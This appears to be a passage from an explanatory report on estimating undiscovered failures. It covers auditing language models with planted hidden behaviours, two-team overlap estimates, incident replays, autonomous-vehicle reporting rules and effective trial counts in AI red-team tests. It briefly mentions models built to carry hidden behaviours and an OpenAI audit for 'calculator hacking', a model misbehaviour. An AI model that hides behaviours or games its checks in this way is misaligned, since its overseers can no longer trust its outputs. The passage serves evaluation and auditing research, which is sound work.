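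Researchers also have to check that the faults are there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than a comparison model. Only seven passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the planted behaviour is weak or absent.

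Planted faults may also be easier to find than the ones that matter. *Will It Break in Production?* (2026), a study of Python software, treats the faults that testing catches and those that escape into use as statistically different populations. People can also only plant faults they have thought of, so this design can't measure how well a team would find faults nobody had imagined.

### Comparing two independent teams

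Two teams can search the same system independently, and the overlap between their lists then gives an estimate of the total, as it did for the two hospital teams. If they find n1 and n2 failures, and m are on both lists, the estimate is:

> N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the first team finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all the failures. That makes the total about 60. Together the teams found 50, which leaves about 10 that both missed. Software testers use this method on individual programs, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes.

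The formula fails when the lists have nothing in common, because it divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) uses a corrected version:

> N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In its example, one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none, which gives a total of 12. A reviewer who found nothing can't help us estimate what the other one missed, so this total isn't good evidence that no defects remain.

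Shared blind spots, such as the hospital teams' missed doses, make the estimate too low. Suppose the system in the first example also has 40 failures that neither team could have imagined. The teams' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 100. Using different methods, such as simulation for one team and hazard analysis for the other, should reduce this problem but won't eliminate it.

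### Replaying incidents in the old simulator

After a real incident, a developer could go back to the simulator, software and test catalogue that it had the day before. The result would help show why it had not prevented the incident:

| What the old simulator and tests show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The simulator can't represent the incident | The failure was outside its range |
| It can, but the catalogue has no similar test | Nobody thought of the situation and no search reached it |
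| A similar test exists and the software passed | The simulation differed from reality in a way that mattered |
| A similar test exists and the software failed | The developer had evidence of the danger but didn't act on it in time |

The developer has to use the simulator from before the incident, because engineers often improve it afterward, and the new version would make the failure look easier to foresee. The developer should give the old tools to people who don't know about the incident, so that knowledge of it doesn't steer the search. They should also replay some ordinary drives to check whether the simulator produces failures in those too.

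OpenAI's later audit for calculator hacking was a replay of this kind, though it covered only one fairly common misbehaviour.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders could not carry out most of these studies with the records that American regulators now require:

| Record | Current requirement |
|---|---|
| Crashes and their severity | NHTSA and California both require reports |
| Miles driven | California requires them, but NHTSA does not |
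| Miles driven by each software version | NHTSA's crash data give the version but no miles |
| Near misses and similar events | California requires reports of hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars. NHTSA does not require near misses |
| Failures found before release, and their repairs | NHTSA requires reports of safety defects. California requires a description of the safety case |
| Old simulators and test catalogues | California can request information about specific incidents |

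California's requirements come from rules it updated on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the new measures, and a company's duties depend on its type of permit, according to Inside Global Tech. Developers have to explain how their evidence supports the safety case, but they don't have to submit all of that evidence, so an outsider can't count on seeing which failures a company found, or when.

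A federal order requires companies to report serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones monthly. NHTSA, which issued the order, describes it in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) as an early-warning system for defects, and did not design it for comparing crash rates. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the reporting burden. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give researchers a chance to ask for more data.

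The most obvious gap in the data is mileage. Companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless miles, according to IIHS, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang compares types of crash instead of rates, which can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often.

Even Waymo's total mileage is not enough to study a staggered release, which needs mileage for each city, month and software version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* found only three version labels among 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, so the labels may well be too broad to show individual repairs. More data will not necessarily settle the question either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a crash rate comparison is only as reliable as the match between the groups in geography, road type and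 operating conditions.

For AI models, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a short form for developers to complete when a test finds no failures. They would state the number of trials, how many responses the model gave to each prompt, and how strongly those responses were correlated. Laboratories already have all of this data. If a model gives n responses in total, with m to each prompt and a correlation of ρ between responses to the same prompt, the effective number of independent trials is n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]. With a correlation of 0.5, ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 1,800 independent trials, not 10,000.
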